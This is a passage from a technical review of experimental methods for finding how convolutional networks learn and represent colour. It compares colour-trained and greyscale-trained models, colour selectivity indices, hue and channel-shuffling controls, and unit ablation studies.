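Wang and colleagues trace much of this failure to batch normalisation, which divides each channel's activations by their typical spread, as estimated during training. Some first-layer filters have red, green and blue weights that nearly cancel, so they respond to differences between the colour channels and hardly at all to grey. During training on grey images, the estimated spread for these filters becomes much smaller. If it falls from 20 to 0.2, a colour image that makes the filter produce 20 gives a normalised value of 100 instead of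 1, which disturbs all the later layers.

The researchers tested this explanation by adding a training penalty that reduced the number of colour-sensitive filters. The grey-trained YOLO11s then scored 0.834 on both kinds of image, so its earlier failure was evidently not due to a lack of learned information about colour. A grey-trained network can respond strongly to colour without having learned anything about it. A large difference in activation between paired models is therefore weak evidence that the colour-trained model has learned to encode colour.

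The face recognition networks of Bhatta and colleagues were also ordinary convolutional networks, but they were trained from random weights and behaved quite differently. Those trained on grey images did almost as well on colour test images as those trained on colour. In the grey-trained ResNet-50, each first-layer filter had nearly the same weights for red, green and blue, so the network in effect converted colour images to grey. The training procedure steadily shrank all weights, which probably removed the random differences between the channels.

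### How far the effect depends on the dataset

Removing colour from the test images lowers accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (*Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, 2020) trained ResNet-18 from scratch on the colour images of six datasets and tested it on colour images, grey images and images with shuffled channels. The table gives the accuracies for five of the datasets.

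| Dataset | Colour | Greyscale | Shuffled channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-Flowers (102 kinds of flower) | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| CUB-200 (200 kinds of bird) | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 59.1% | 29.9% | 22.9% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds) | 68.6% | 47.8% | 31.8% |
| STL-10 (10 kinds of object) | 70.3% | 64.1% | 52.5% |

Other architectures showed a similar pattern, so Singh and colleagues conclude that reliance on colour depends more on the dataset than on the architecture. They suggest that this reliance may increase with the number of classes. The earlier *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) used only 16 categories, and its results fit this suggestion. Three colour-trained networks lost an average of 4.81% in accuracy when the images were grey, and people lost 1.88%. Shuffled channels reduce accuracy more than greyscale does in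 every row, presumably because a wrong colour is evidence for a wrong class.

When Singh and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy on grey flowers rose from 16.9% to 64.8%. The pretrained network had also never been trained to name grey flowers, but it relied less on colour.

The drop in accuracy is much smaller for networks trained on grey images. Zhouluo (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities*, trained networks separately on colour and grey versions of two datasets. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 reached 87.1% accuracy with colour images and 84.7% with grey. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, it reached 58.6% and 52.9%. A simpler network without convolutions had a larger drop on CIFAR-10, from 55.2% to 45.9%.

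Together, the two studies give three of the four results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The colour-trained network reached about 60% on colour images in both studies, and 29.9% on grey images in the study by Singh and colleagues. Zhouluo's grey-trained network reached 55.3% on grey images. Training on grey images thus seems to recover about 25 of the 30 points that the colour-trained network loses on them, though the comparison is rough because the training procedures differed.

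Colour hardly affects accuracy in face recognition. Bhatta and colleagues tested networks on five sets of mostly colour images and averaged the results. With one of their two training methods, ResNet-18 scored 96.38% after training on colour and 96.13% after training on grey, while the deeper ResNet-101 scored 97.45% and 97.48%. They suggest that shallow networks depend more on simple cues such as colour. They also found that a person's skin colour varied so much between photographs that it was little help in identifying them. When they gave ResNet-50 only one filter in its first layer, the filter learned a greyscale conversion, and accuracy barely changed.

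Colour can also be informative but redundant. Dalton and colleagues trained a separate network on each version of their tissue images to recognise high-grade tumours. The probability that a network scored a high-grade case above a case that was not high-grade was 0.85 with the original images, 0.86 with greyscale and 0.81 with colour only. Removing colour did not reduce performance, but colour alone worked nearly as well, so the results don't show which kind of information the network trained on the original images used. All of these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so even the one trained on greyscale had probably already learned about colour.

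### Information in the data and its location in the model

In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) went furthest in training a separate network on each version. They generated 16,000 images with four AI image generators and trained ResNet-50 to identify which generator made each one. The network scored 100% on new images, compared with 25% for guessing.

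The researchers then trained a new ResNet-50 on each of several reduced versions of the images. Accuracy was 59.50% with outlines of the objects, 87.72% with maps of estimated distance from the camera, and 99.75% with maps of estimated surface colour without lighting effects. It was 99.94% with strong random changes to the colours, 97.99% with heavy noise, and still 84.74% when only 2 × 2 pixels remained.

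These accuracies show what information the images contain. The network that reached 87.72% was trained only on distance maps. The network trained on the original images may not use distance, because texture is enough to classify them. Even if it does use distance, the accuracy of a different network can't show which layers or units in the original-image network are responsible.

In a second experiment, Peng and colleagues tested how much a network used the colour information available to it. They calculated 225 simple statistics for each image and trained a small network on all of them, which scored 99.84%. A network trained only on the colour statistics scored 93.28%. When they shuffled the colour statistics between test images, the network trained on all 225 still scored 96.36%, so it used colour, but far less than the 93.28% might suggest. Similarly, a difference in accuracy between paired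 colour and grey models can justify a search for colour components, but it doesn't show where they are.

### Other differences between the two models

Two trained networks differ in many ways besides the property of interest, and any of these differences could make a component look as if it encodes colour. For example, starting weights are usually random, so unit 12 in one network has no particular relation to unit 12 in another. Giving both models the same starting weights makes their units comparable at first, although they may diverge during training. Pretrained weights are a poor choice because they usually come from training on colour images.

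Networks also train on small random batches of images, and the order affects the result. Both models should therefore receive the same images in the same order, with the same random crops and flips. One model can still do better by chance, so the experimenter should train several pairs with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order). Zhouluo, who mainly used a single seed, gives two accuracies for what appears to be the same colour-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 85.6% and 86.8%. That difference is about half the reported gap between colour and grey training.

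Both conditions need repeated runs. Bhatta and colleagues trained each colour baseline five times but each grey model only once, and their statistical test treated the grey result as exact. In one comparison, the colour runs averaged 97.18% with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the grey run scored 97.10%, which they count as a significant difference. If grey runs vary as much as colour runs, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

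Even repeated runs need a baseline, because networks trained on the same task can differ considerably. Hermann and Lampinen measured how differently each network responded to every pair of images, then correlated these measurements between networks. The correlation was 0.62 between two networks trained to classify shape, but only 0.41 between two trained to classify texture. A correlation of 0.5 between a colour-trained and a grey-trained network would mean little without a baseline, so the experimenter should also compare two networks trained on the same distribution, such as two trained on colour images. These two must differ in something, such as the order of the images, because otherwise they would be practically identical and any other pair would look different by comparison. The colour and grey models should then differ in the same way.

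The number of input channels is easier to control. A network built for single-channel images has only a third as many first-layer weights as one built for colour. Copying the grey value into all three channels lets both models have the same architecture, and Singh, Zhouluo, Bhatta and Wang all did this. The three channels should also stay equal when the program standardises the images. Many programs subtract a different average from each channel, which would make the copies slightly unequal. Lengyel and colleagues used one average and one spread for all channels because separate values would have distorted their hue rotations, and they found no effect on performance.

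Final accuracy is harder to match. If the grey-trained network is less accurate overall, its units of every kind may be weaker or noisier, including many that have nothing to do with colour. On faces, the accuracies match without any adjustment, but only because colour contributes so little. On other datasets, the experimenter can stop training the colour model early or give it fewer images. In Zhouluo's results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a colour model trained on 30,000 images reached 54.4%, close to the 55.3% of the grey model trained on 50,000.

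Such a pair matches in accuracy but differs in the amount or length of training, which could also change the units. If colour helps with the task, no single pair can match in every respect. The experimenter can train one pair for equal lengths and another to equal accuracy, and trust only the differences that appear in both. Saving copies of the networks throughout training keeps the extra computation fairly small. Zhouluo instead reports each network at the point where its test accuracy was highest, so the colour and grey models may have had different amounts of training.

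The most troublesome difference is that a network trained without colour has to rely more on other properties. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, Hermann and Lampinen found that AlexNet represented colour much better than shape. In some layers, shape was harder to decode than before training. Without colour, the network would have had to learn shape. A component that differs between a colour-trained and a greyscale-trained model might therefore encode shape or texture in one of them, rather than colour in the other.

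One safeguard is to measure the responses to shape and texture separately. They can't be inferred from the response to colour, because reliance on shape and indifference to colour don't always occur together. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), a network trained to favour shape over texture did no better on grey photographs than an ordinary one. Another safeguard is to train a third model on randomly recoloured images. Like the grey-trained model, it has to rely on shape and texture, but its training images contain colour. If a component responds to hue in this model and in the colour-trained one but has no counterpart in the grey-trained one, a shift towards shape is an unlikely explanation.

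Some components may also change whenever the training images lose information of any kind. Comparing models trained on images that differ in an unrelated property, such as sharp and blurred colour images, can reveal these components. The blur should lower accuracy about as much as greyscale conversion does, since a milder blur might be too weak to change them. Components that differ as much between the sharp and blurred models as between the colour and greyscale models are poor candidates for encoding colour.

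## Comparing what units respond to after different training

An experimenter can train two networks on different images, then compare how many units in each are tuned to colour, and to which hues. This doesn't require matching individual units between the networks.

### Measuring a unit's colour tuning

In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) use a test that physiologists developed for cells in the visual system. They show a network 360 vivid colours, one for each degree of the colour wheel, and plot a unit's response against hue. Red is at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. They use the unit's response to a black image as the baseline.

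A unit is opponent if its response rises above the baseline for some hues and falls below it for others. It is non-opponent if hues move its response in only one direction, and unresponsive if no hue changes it. If the single-pixel filter with weights of 1 for red, −1 for green and 0 for blue also adds a constant of 50 to its total, its response is 50 to black and 305 to pure red. Pure green gives a total of −205, which becomes a response of 0, so the unit is opponent. A filter with three positive weights is non-opponent, because every other colour gives it a higher total than black.

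The black baseline also helps separate hue from brightness. The 360 colours have the same nominal lightness, but their luma ranges from 29 for blue to 226 for yellow. A unit whose response simply rises with brightness therefore has a tuning curve that peaks at yellow. Because all the colours are brighter than black, the curve never crosses the baseline, and the unit counts as non-opponent.

Some non-opponent units are colour-selective. Harris and colleagues examined one whose response never fell below baseline but had a distinct peak at blue. Counting only opponent units will miss units like this one.

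Harris and colleagues apply the same rule to grey stripes of varying angle, width and position. Some stripes raise a spatially opponent unit's response and others lower it, as with units that detect edges. They call a unit double opponent if it is both colour-opponent and spatially opponent.

### The colour selectivity index

Plain colours are a poor test for many units in deeper layers. Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, found that these units tend to respond to combinations of colour and shape, such as parts of objects. Researchers can instead start from the photographs that activate a unit most.

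Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, collect up to 100 such image patches for each unit and average them, giving more weight to patches that activate the unit more strongly. If the unit responds to red mushrooms, the average looks like a blurred red mushroom. If the patches have many different colours, the average is greyish. The colour selectivity index measures how far the average patch varies in colour instead of brightness:

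α = arccos(b · v / (|b| |v|)) / 90°

Here b is the direction from black to white in a colour space, v is the direction in which the pixels of the average patch vary most, and the arccosine is the angle between them in degrees. A patch that varies only from dark to light has an angle of 0° and an index of 0, while one that varies between red and an equally bright cyan has an angle of 90° and an index of 1.

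Rafegas and colleagues applied the index to VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers trained on ImageNet. About 40% of units were colour-selective in the first layer, 30% in the second, and 20% in the deeper layers. The layers grow from 96 to 512 units, so the number of colour-selective units still rises, from about 38 in the first layer to about 100 in each of the last three. Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, varied the hue and colourfulness of segments within the preferred patches for three similar networks. They found high colour sensitivity in the last convolutional layer, so colour can matter there even though a smaller share of units is colour-selective.

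The index describes the patches that a unit prefers, and this can be misleading. Suppose a unit recognises strawberries by their shape. Its preferred patches are red, so its index is high, even if grey strawberries activate it just as strongly. Another index from the same research group avoids this problem by comparing the unit's responses to each patch in colour (w) and in grey (w′). Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures*, give it as

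CSI = 1 − Σw′ / Σw

If a unit's responses add up to 80 in colour and 20 in grey, its index is 0.75. The strawberry unit has an index of 0.

The share of units counted as colour-selective depends heavily on the threshold. Bianco (2025), in *Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks*, counted a unit as colour-selective if its response to grey digits was less than a quarter of its response to coloured ones. This gave 1.4% of the output units of ResNet-18, compared with 15.5% for a vision transformer also trained on ImageNet. If the grey response can be up to 90% of the colour response, the shares are 65.0% and 67.6%. Because a single threshold can create or hide a large difference between two networks, experimenters should compare the whole distribution of selectivity scores.

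Bianco's results also suggest that training affects the share of colour-selective units. In a transformer first trained on photographs with hashtags, 28.1% of units were colour-selective, compared with 15.5% in another of the same design. But the two models' training differed in labels as well as images, so the images may not explain the increase.

Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues trained three architectures on each of four image collections. The distribution of the index in the last block of layers varied with the collection but was quite similar across architectures. In three collections, the number of units that preferred a hue correlated at above 0.60 with how common that hue was in the images. In the fourth, photographs of flowers, the correlation was only 0.17–0.32. Yellow-green was the most common hue in those photographs, but it appeared mainly in the background, and more units preferred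 the orange-yellow of the flowers. This suggests that tuning depends on how useful a colour is for the task as well as how common it is.

A unit's preferred patches also depend on which photographs are searched, which weakens these comparisons. Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues tested each network on images from its own collection, so part of the difference between collections may come from the test images. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.965 between the hues that units in CLIP prefer and the hues in ImageNet, but their result has the same weakness because they took the preferred patches from ImageNet. Paired models need identical test images, and artificial colours such as those Harris and colleagues used have the further advantage of favouring neither training set.

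### Colour tuning in 2,490 networks

Harris and colleagues carried out the largest comparison of this kind. Their network begins with two convolutional layers modelled on the retina. The second is a bottleneck of 1 to 32 channels, which must carry all the information about the image. Up to four more convolutional layers follow, and the final layers classify the object.

Six bottleneck widths and five depths give 30 designs. In the core experiments, Harris and colleagues trained each design ten times on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, giving 300 networks. They did the same in eight other settings with different images or colour formats, but trained each design only three times on ImageNet, bringing the total to 2,490 networks.

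In the core experiments, narrower bottlenecks had a larger share of colour-opponent units, approaching 100% for bottlenecks with a single channel. The share in a single-channel bottleneck can only be 0 or 100%, so this result would mean little without repeated training runs. The layer after a narrow bottleneck consisted mostly of non-opponent units. With wide bottlenecks, the two layers had much more similar shares of opponent units.

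All 300 networks were trained on the same images, so architecture alone can change the number and location of colour-opponent units. Harris and colleagues suggest that a narrow bottleneck forces the network to encode colour efficiently.

The researchers also tested networks with random starting weights and found no opponent units. They conclude that training produces all of the opponency. However, the result may partly follow from their definition of an opponent unit. The constants that filters add to their totals commonly start at zero, in which case every unit's response to black is zero. Because negative totals also become zero, no colour can then lower the response below that.

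A second control used networks whose random weights had the same average and spread as those of a trained network. These networks contained some opponent units, but the units were not concentrated in narrow bottlenecks. The concentration is therefore better evidence of learning than the presence of opponent units alone.

### Rotating and shuffling the colours

After training on ordinary photographs, most colour-opponent units responded most strongly to hues at the extremes of the red, green and blue values, especially green and magenta. Other units responded most strongly to hues between these extremes, such as orange-red.

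To find out where the preferences came from, Harris and colleagues rotated the hue of every training image by 90°. The orange-red peak moved by exactly 90°, to green. The preferences for extreme values moved only to the nearest extremes. The extremes are 60° apart on the colour wheel, so an exact 90° shift would have put these preferences between two of them. The photographs seem to determine the orange-red preference, while the input format seems to constrain the others.

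Results for another colour format, CIELAB, support this. CIELAB uses three numbers to represent lightness, position between green and red, and position between blue and yellow. Networks trained on CIELAB images had almost the same distribution of opponent units, and some units still preferred orange-red.

House numbers are a better test than a fixed rotation of whether colour tuning depends on colour being useful. A digit's colour does little to identify it, while a fixed rotation leaves colour as informative as before. Networks trained to read house numbers had many spatially opponent units but far fewer colour-opponent units than networks trained on CIFAR-10, and narrowing the bottleneck raised the number of colour-opponent units only slightly. But the house-number photographs differ from those in CIFAR-10 in many other ways.

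Harris and colleagues came closest to changing only the usefulness of colour by randomly shuffling the red, green and blue channels of the CIFAR-10 images. This removed most of the colour-opponent units and left the spatially opponent ones. This may be because shuffling changes the output of filters that subtract one channel from another. For a reddish pixel (200, 60, 50), a filter with weights of 1, −1 and 0 gives 140, 150, 10, −10, −140 or −150, depending on the order of the channels, while a filter with three weights of 1 always gives 310. Training on shuffled images presumably favours the second kind of filter, which responds to brightness.

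The researchers also trained networks on greyscale images, and spatially opponent units developed much as they had with colour images. These networks have only one input channel, which cannot represent hue, so their lack of colour tuning follows from the input format. An experimenter could train a network on grey values copied into three channels and then apply the hue test, but the result would largely reflect the random starting weights.

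Shuffling is therefore the more informative control. The shuffled networks have the same three input channels as the ordinary ones, can be given the same hue test, and were trained on vivid colours throughout. They could have developed colour-opponent units but mostly did not, which suggests that colour opponency depends on colours being consistent from image to image, not just present. Sugita's monkeys, reared under light of randomly changing colour, are a biological parallel.

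Shuffling also lowered accuracy, sometimes below that of the greyscale networks. A general failure to learn is unlikely to explain why the networks had fewer colour-opponent units, because it might have reduced tuned units of every kind, and spatial opponency remained. Colour opponency also does not simply follow accuracy, since the largest house-number networks were over 90% accurate and still had few colour-opponent units.

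The shuffled networks may still process colour in a way that the hue test can't detect. Each test stimulus has a single hue, so a unit that responds to the boundary between any two hues would not count as colour-opponent. Such a unit could still be useful to these networks, because shuffling preserves the contrast between an apple and its leaves, for example.

Other changes to the training images were less selective. Harris and colleagues cut the images into squares and rearranged them to try to remove spatial opponency. Spatial opponency fell somewhat in the bottleneck layer, but colour opponency fell by as much, even though rearranging the squares did not change any colours. A loss of colour tuning alone therefore does not prove that the training images lacked useful colour information. The shuffling result is more convincing because spatial opponency stayed the same in that experiment.

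### Training without vertical or horizontal edges

The same approach works for other visual properties. In *The development of active binocular vision under normal and alternate rearing conditions*, Klimmasch, Schneider and colleagues (2021) simulated an animal that looks at textured surfaces with two eyes. The model's 800 units learn to encode small patches of the two eyes' images efficiently, while a separate part learns to point both eyes at the same spot. They trained the model on ordinary images and on images with either the horizontal or the vertical edges blurred away, using the same starting weights and image order each time.

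Fitting a small striped pattern to each unit's weights gave its preferred orientation. After ordinary training, many units preferred vertical or horizontal edges and few preferred slanted ones. When the training data had no horizontal edges, the peak at horizontal disappeared and more units preferred vertical, and removing vertical edges had the opposite effect. These results are averages over five simulations, and they agree with experiments on animals reared in striped surroundings.

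Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found face-selective units in a network that had never seen a face. The results may differ because faces share many features with other objects, whereas blurring removes nearly all the evidence of a horizontal edge. The tasks also differed. The units in the binocular model learn to reconstruct their input, and representing patterns that never occur in it would do little to improve the reconstruction.

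Klimmasch and colleagues also found that tuning can change when the images stay the same. When they disabled the model's control of its eyes, fewer units preferred vertical edges. If the eyes are slightly misaligned sideways, a vertical edge appears in a different place in each eye, while a horizontal edge looks the same to both. A model whose eyes are usually almost aligned therefore needs several units for the same vertical edge, one for each small displacement. When the eyes move at random, large displacements become common, and single units cannot represent them.

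This complicates the edge experiment, because models trained without vertical or horizontal edges also aligned their eyes less accurately. Blurring may therefore have altered the tuning partly through the eye movements. An ordinary image classifier has no eye movements, but removing colour from its training images could have a similar indirect effect. It could change the earlier layers, which supply the input to later units, and so alter those units' tuning to properties other than colour.

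### Counting shape and texture units

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, compared versions of ResNet-50 trained on different images. One was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Another was trained on stylised copies, in which the original textures had been replaced, so that shape was a better guide to the object than texture. A third was trained on both kinds, then trained further on the ordinary photographs.

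To estimate how many units encode shape, the researchers made pairs of images with the same shape but different textures. A shape unit should respond similarly to both images, so its two responses should be correlated across pairs. If the responses follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, their mutual information is at least −½ log(1 − ρ²). The researchers did the same for texture, using pairs of different objects with the same texture. They then divided the 2,048 units of the last stage among shape, texture and everything else according to the total correlations.

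| Training images | Shape | Texture | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 349 | 692 | 1,007 |
| Stylised | 536 | 477 | 1,035 |
| Both, then ordinary | 376 | 640 | 1,032 |

Stylised training raised the estimated number of shape units by 187 and lowered the estimated number of texture units by 215. Making texture less useful therefore seems to have increased the number of shape units, and removing colour could do the same.

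The difference was mostly in the late layers. In the first three of the network's five stages, the shares of units for shape and texture hardly depended on the training images. In the last stage, shape accounted for 17.0% of the units after ordinary training and 26.2% after stylised training.

The differences between networks are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers. The formula for dividing up the units always gives each category a share, even if no unit encodes it. It assigned 276 shape units to a network that could process only 9 × 9 pixels at a time, though some of that network's units may respond to small pieces of outline. A different method, network dissection, found 499 texture units in the ordinary ResNet-50, compared with the formula's 692.

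Having more shape units also doesn't always make shape easier to recover. Islam and colleagues trained a small additional network to trace the outlines of objects from the last layer's activations. With ordinary photographs, the traced outlines overlapped the true ones by 79.8% for the ordinary network and 76.4% for the stylised one. With stylised photographs, the overlap was 45.7% for the ordinary network and 60.3% for the stylised one.

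### Tuning and usefulness

A network may not use a unit that is tuned to colour, like the idle colour unit in the apple example. Conversely, units with little colour tuning can be useful for a colour task. Bianco trained linear probes to name vehicle colours from the output of DINOv2, then tried to improve the results by changing how much different units contributed. Bianco left the more colour-selective units unchanged and replaced the size of each non-selective unit's activation with its square root, which made these activations larger because they were all between −1 and 1. For the largest version of DINOv2, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 60.3%.

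Bianco calls this a boost to colour selectivity, but it amplified the units with the least colour tuning rather than those with the most. This may have helped because small responses to colour in hundreds of these units add up, or only because the new scale made the probe easier to train.

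## Removing colour-tuned units from differently trained models

An experimenter can test whether a network relies on its colour-tuned units by removing them and checking which images the network no longer classifies correctly. The experimenter ranks the units in a layer by colour sensitivity and removes growing numbers of them, starting with the most sensitive. After each removal, the network classifies the same test images in colour and in greyscale. The experimenter then restores all the units and repeats the procedure, starting with the least sensitive. The experimenter does not train the network further before testing it, because the remaining weights could adapt to the removal.

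### The extra loss on colour images

A fall in accuracy on colour images is hard to interpret alone, because a unit that responds to colour often responds to edges too. A greyscale copy keeps most of the edges, so the fall in accuracy on greyscale images gives a rough estimate of the damage that has nothing to do with colour. Subtracting it gives the extra loss on colour images:

E = (fall in accuracy on colour images) − (fall in accuracy on greyscale images)

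The experimenter calculates E for each paired model and compares the two values. Suppose the models start with the same invented accuracies as in the earlier two-by-two test, and the experimenter removes the 20 most colour-sensitive units from each.

| | Colour images | Greyscale images | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on colour | 90% → 60% | 70% → 62% | 30 − 8 = 22 points |
| Trained on greyscale | 80% → 70% | 84% → 75% | 10 − 9 = 1 point |

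The colour-trained model used its colour-tuned units mainly on colour images, while the greyscale-trained model used its own about equally on colour and greyscale images. The 21-point difference is the evidence that training on colour made the network depend on such units.

The simplest case is a first-layer filter with weights of 1 for red, −1 for green and 0 for blue. It has the same activation for every grey pixel, so fixing it at that value can affect accuracy only on colour images. Most filters respond to both colour and brightness, which makes the subtraction only approximate.

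The closest experiments to this test come from a research group at MIT that studies children who gained their sight late.

### Greyscale images before colour images

*Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2024) tested 10 children who were born blind and gained sight through surgery. Months or years later, the children were much worse at recognising objects in greyscale pictures than in colour ones. Normally sighted children of the same age showed no such drop. The researchers suggest that newborns, whose colour vision is poor, first learn to recognise objects by brightness. Children who gain sight later have good colour vision from the start and may come to rely too much on colour.

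The researchers tested this idea by training AlexNet on colour and greyscale images in different orders. According to MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color*, a network trained on greyscale images and then colour ones recognised both kinds accurately and also handled images with altered colours. A network trained only on colour images did well on those but poorly on greyscale or recoloured ones.

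A third network was trained on colour images first and greyscale images second. It recognised greyscale images less well than the network that had started with them, so the benefit did not come simply from training on both kinds. Yale Scientific's *Hue's the Thing…* reports instead that the third network became very good at identifying greyscale images but could no longer identify colour images well, though the order of training mattered in both accounts.

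The researchers examined the networks' internal organisation and found that those trained first on greyscale images relied on brightness and changed little after colour images were introduced. For an ablation test, such a network is in one way a better comparison than one trained only on greyscale, because its response to colour comes from training and not from its random starting weights. But it was also trained on plenty of colour images, so the comparison shows the effect of early greyscale training rather than of having no colour training at all.

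The result may not extend to newer networks. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) reports results for 76 networks, most of them trained on colour photographs from ImageNet. These networks lost very little accuracy when the test photographs were grey, even at a fifth of the normal contrast. The researchers excluded 12 other networks, including AlexNet, because their accuracy on the low-contrast images was below 50%.

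### Points or log-odds

In *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, Wallis and Martin (2025) dispute the evidence from the children. They point out that some of the normally sighted children scored close to 100%, so their scores had little room to rise when colour was available. A comparison in percentage points may therefore understate how much colour helped them, and the same problem affects ablation.

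Wallis and Martin reanalysed the individual answers on the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. This scale gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. The data were about 3 to 33 times more probable under a model in which colour helped both groups equally than under one in which it helped them differently, depending on the prior assumptions.

Henrik Singmann, a referee for Wallis and Martin, reproduced both results, finding a difference between the groups in raw accuracy but none in log-odds. He thinks either scale is defensible, and Wallis and Martin accept that the conclusion depends on which one better describes how the answers arise. In an earlier version of their paper, Wallis and Martin noted that all the children saw the greyscale pictures before the colour ones, so practice could explain some of the improvement with colour.

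The choice of scale can reverse the sign of E. Suppose that removing some units lowers accuracy from 95% to 90% on colour images and from 60% to 50% on greyscale ones. The drop on colour images is smaller in percentage points (5 against 10) but larger in log-odds (0.75 against 0.41). Paired models usually start with different accuracies, so an experimenter should check whether E has the same sign on both scales.

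### Removing filters after blurred greyscale training

The same group later removed units from networks with different training histories. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain a division among the cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain. Magnocellular cells respond to coarse patterns and hardly at all to colour, while parvocellular cells generally respond to finer detail and most are tuned to colour. Newborns' vision is blurred and nearly colourless, which may be why some cells become tuned to coarse, colourless patterns.

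The researchers trained AlexNet on ImageNet for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. The standard version received sharp colour images throughout. The other version, which they call biomimetic, received blurred greyscale images for the first 100 epochs and sharp colour images for the last 100. They doubled the width and height of the first-layer filters, to 22 × 22 pixels, and halved their number to 48 to make each filter's structure easier to measure. They trained each version five times from different random weights.

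They scored a filter's colour sensitivity from its weights instead of its responses. If a filter has weights R, G and B at one pixel, its score there is

m = √(R² + G² + B² − RG − GB − BR)

which is 0 for three equal weights and about 1.73 for weights of 1, −1 and 0. The filter's overall score is the average over its 48 most colourful pixels, about a tenth of the total.

The biomimetic network's filters (which the researchers call receptive fields) were less sensitive to colour and to fine detail than the standard network's. This difference remained even though both networks trained on sharp colour images for the last 100 epochs. Many of the biomimetic filters had low sensitivity to both, like magnocellular cells. In the standard network, the two sensitivities had no clear relationship, apart from a few colourless filters tuned to fine detail.

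The researchers then removed filters and tested whether the networks classified objects by shape or by texture. They used 1,200 images in which the two conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. With all its filters in place, the biomimetic network chose the shape much more often than the standard network did. This preference disappeared when the researchers removed less than a quarter of the filters, starting with the least colour-sensitive. Removing the same share of the most colour-sensitive filters had no comparable effect. In the standard network, the choice between removing the most and the least colour-sensitive filters mattered less.

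Classification accuracy on ordinary photographs followed a similar pattern. The biomimetic network lost more accuracy without its least colour-sensitive filters than without its most colour-sensitive ones, and this difference was larger than in the standard network. As the researchers removed filters, the biomimetic network's accuracies on colour and greyscale images also stayed closer together than the standard network's did. This is compatible with a smaller E but doesn't establish one, because E compares the falls in accuracy, and the standard network's accuracies could be further apart because it was worse at greyscale images before any removal.

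The researchers also compared activations without removing any units. They showed each network 3,000 photographs in colour and in greyscale, and correlated each unit's activations to the two versions. In every layer, the correlations tended to be higher in the biomimetic network, so removing colour from the photographs disturbed its activations less. A high correlation doesn't rule out colour sensitivity, though, because a unit that responded exactly half as strongly to every greyscale copy as to the colour original would have a correlation of 1.

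The main results were similar in all five runs. They also held with 96 filters, with filters of the original size, with half as much training and with a learning rate that fell during training. This consistency is the evidence that the results are reliable, as the researchers ran no formal statistical tests.

However, the biomimetic network's early training images were both grey and blurred, whereas the standard network's were sharp and in colour. The researchers tried three other biomimetic schedules, but these also began with grey, blurred images, and none included sharp greyscale images. The differences from the standard network could therefore come from the missing colour, the blur or the combination. Ranking the filters by spatial frequency (how fine a pattern they respond to) instead of colour gave similar but slightly weaker ablation results, as would be expected if the two rankings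 select many of the same filters.

The main biomimetic schedule and the second one both blurred the images for the first 100 epochs, but the main one introduced colour after 100 epochs and the second after 50. The general pattern was the same under both schedules, so the extra 50 epochs of greyscale were evidently not essential to it. But both networks began with 50 epochs of blurred greyscale images, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without them.

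### Varying colour and blur separately

Training networks on every combination of colour and blur, a factorial design, can separate the effects of the two. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) did this in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, using ResNet-50 and photographs from 565 everyday categories. They used three blur schedules. In one, the images were sharp throughout. In the other two, the images began strongly blurred and the blur decreased over the first 50 of 300 epochs, either steadily or quickly at first. They applied each schedule to both colour and greyscale images and trained ten networks per combination, 60 in all. Every network saw the same photographs in each epoch.

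Colour improved accuracy under all three schedules and changed the effect of blur (p = 0.00008 for the interaction). Networks trained on greyscale images did better if the images were blurred at first, while networks trained on colour images reached roughly the same accuracy under every schedule by epoch 50. The same pattern appeared when Jinsi and colleagues trained the networks further on sharp ImageNet photographs, in colour or greyscale as before. They suggest that networks with access to colour depend less on shape and texture, so blur that emphasises overall shape helps them less.

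If blur affects colour and greyscale images differently, an experimenter cannot find the effect of greyscale in the MIT experiment by measuring the effect of blur in colour-trained networks and subtracting it from the combined effect of blur and greyscale. The experiment needs four versions of the early training images: sharp colour, blurred colour, sharp greyscale and blurred greyscale. Five runs of each would require 20 networks, and the experimenter could repeat the same ablations on all of them.

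Jinsi and colleagues did not remove units. Their greyscale networks had only one input channel, so they could not receive colour images and could not have been used in the full test. The researchers also compared accuracy with each network tested on its own kind of image. The benefit of blur depended on the training procedure, since all the blur schedules gave similar accuracy in initial tests where the learning rate changed during training.

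Two other studies varied colour without blur. Munshi, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Biomimetic-inspired resilient learning*, trained a face recognition network under six colour schedules, including colour throughout, greyscale throughout and a random mixture. Moving from greyscale to colour improved accuracy across a range of colour shifts, and a gradual change worked better than an abrupt one. So early greyscale training can make a network more robust to colour changes even without blur, at least for faces.

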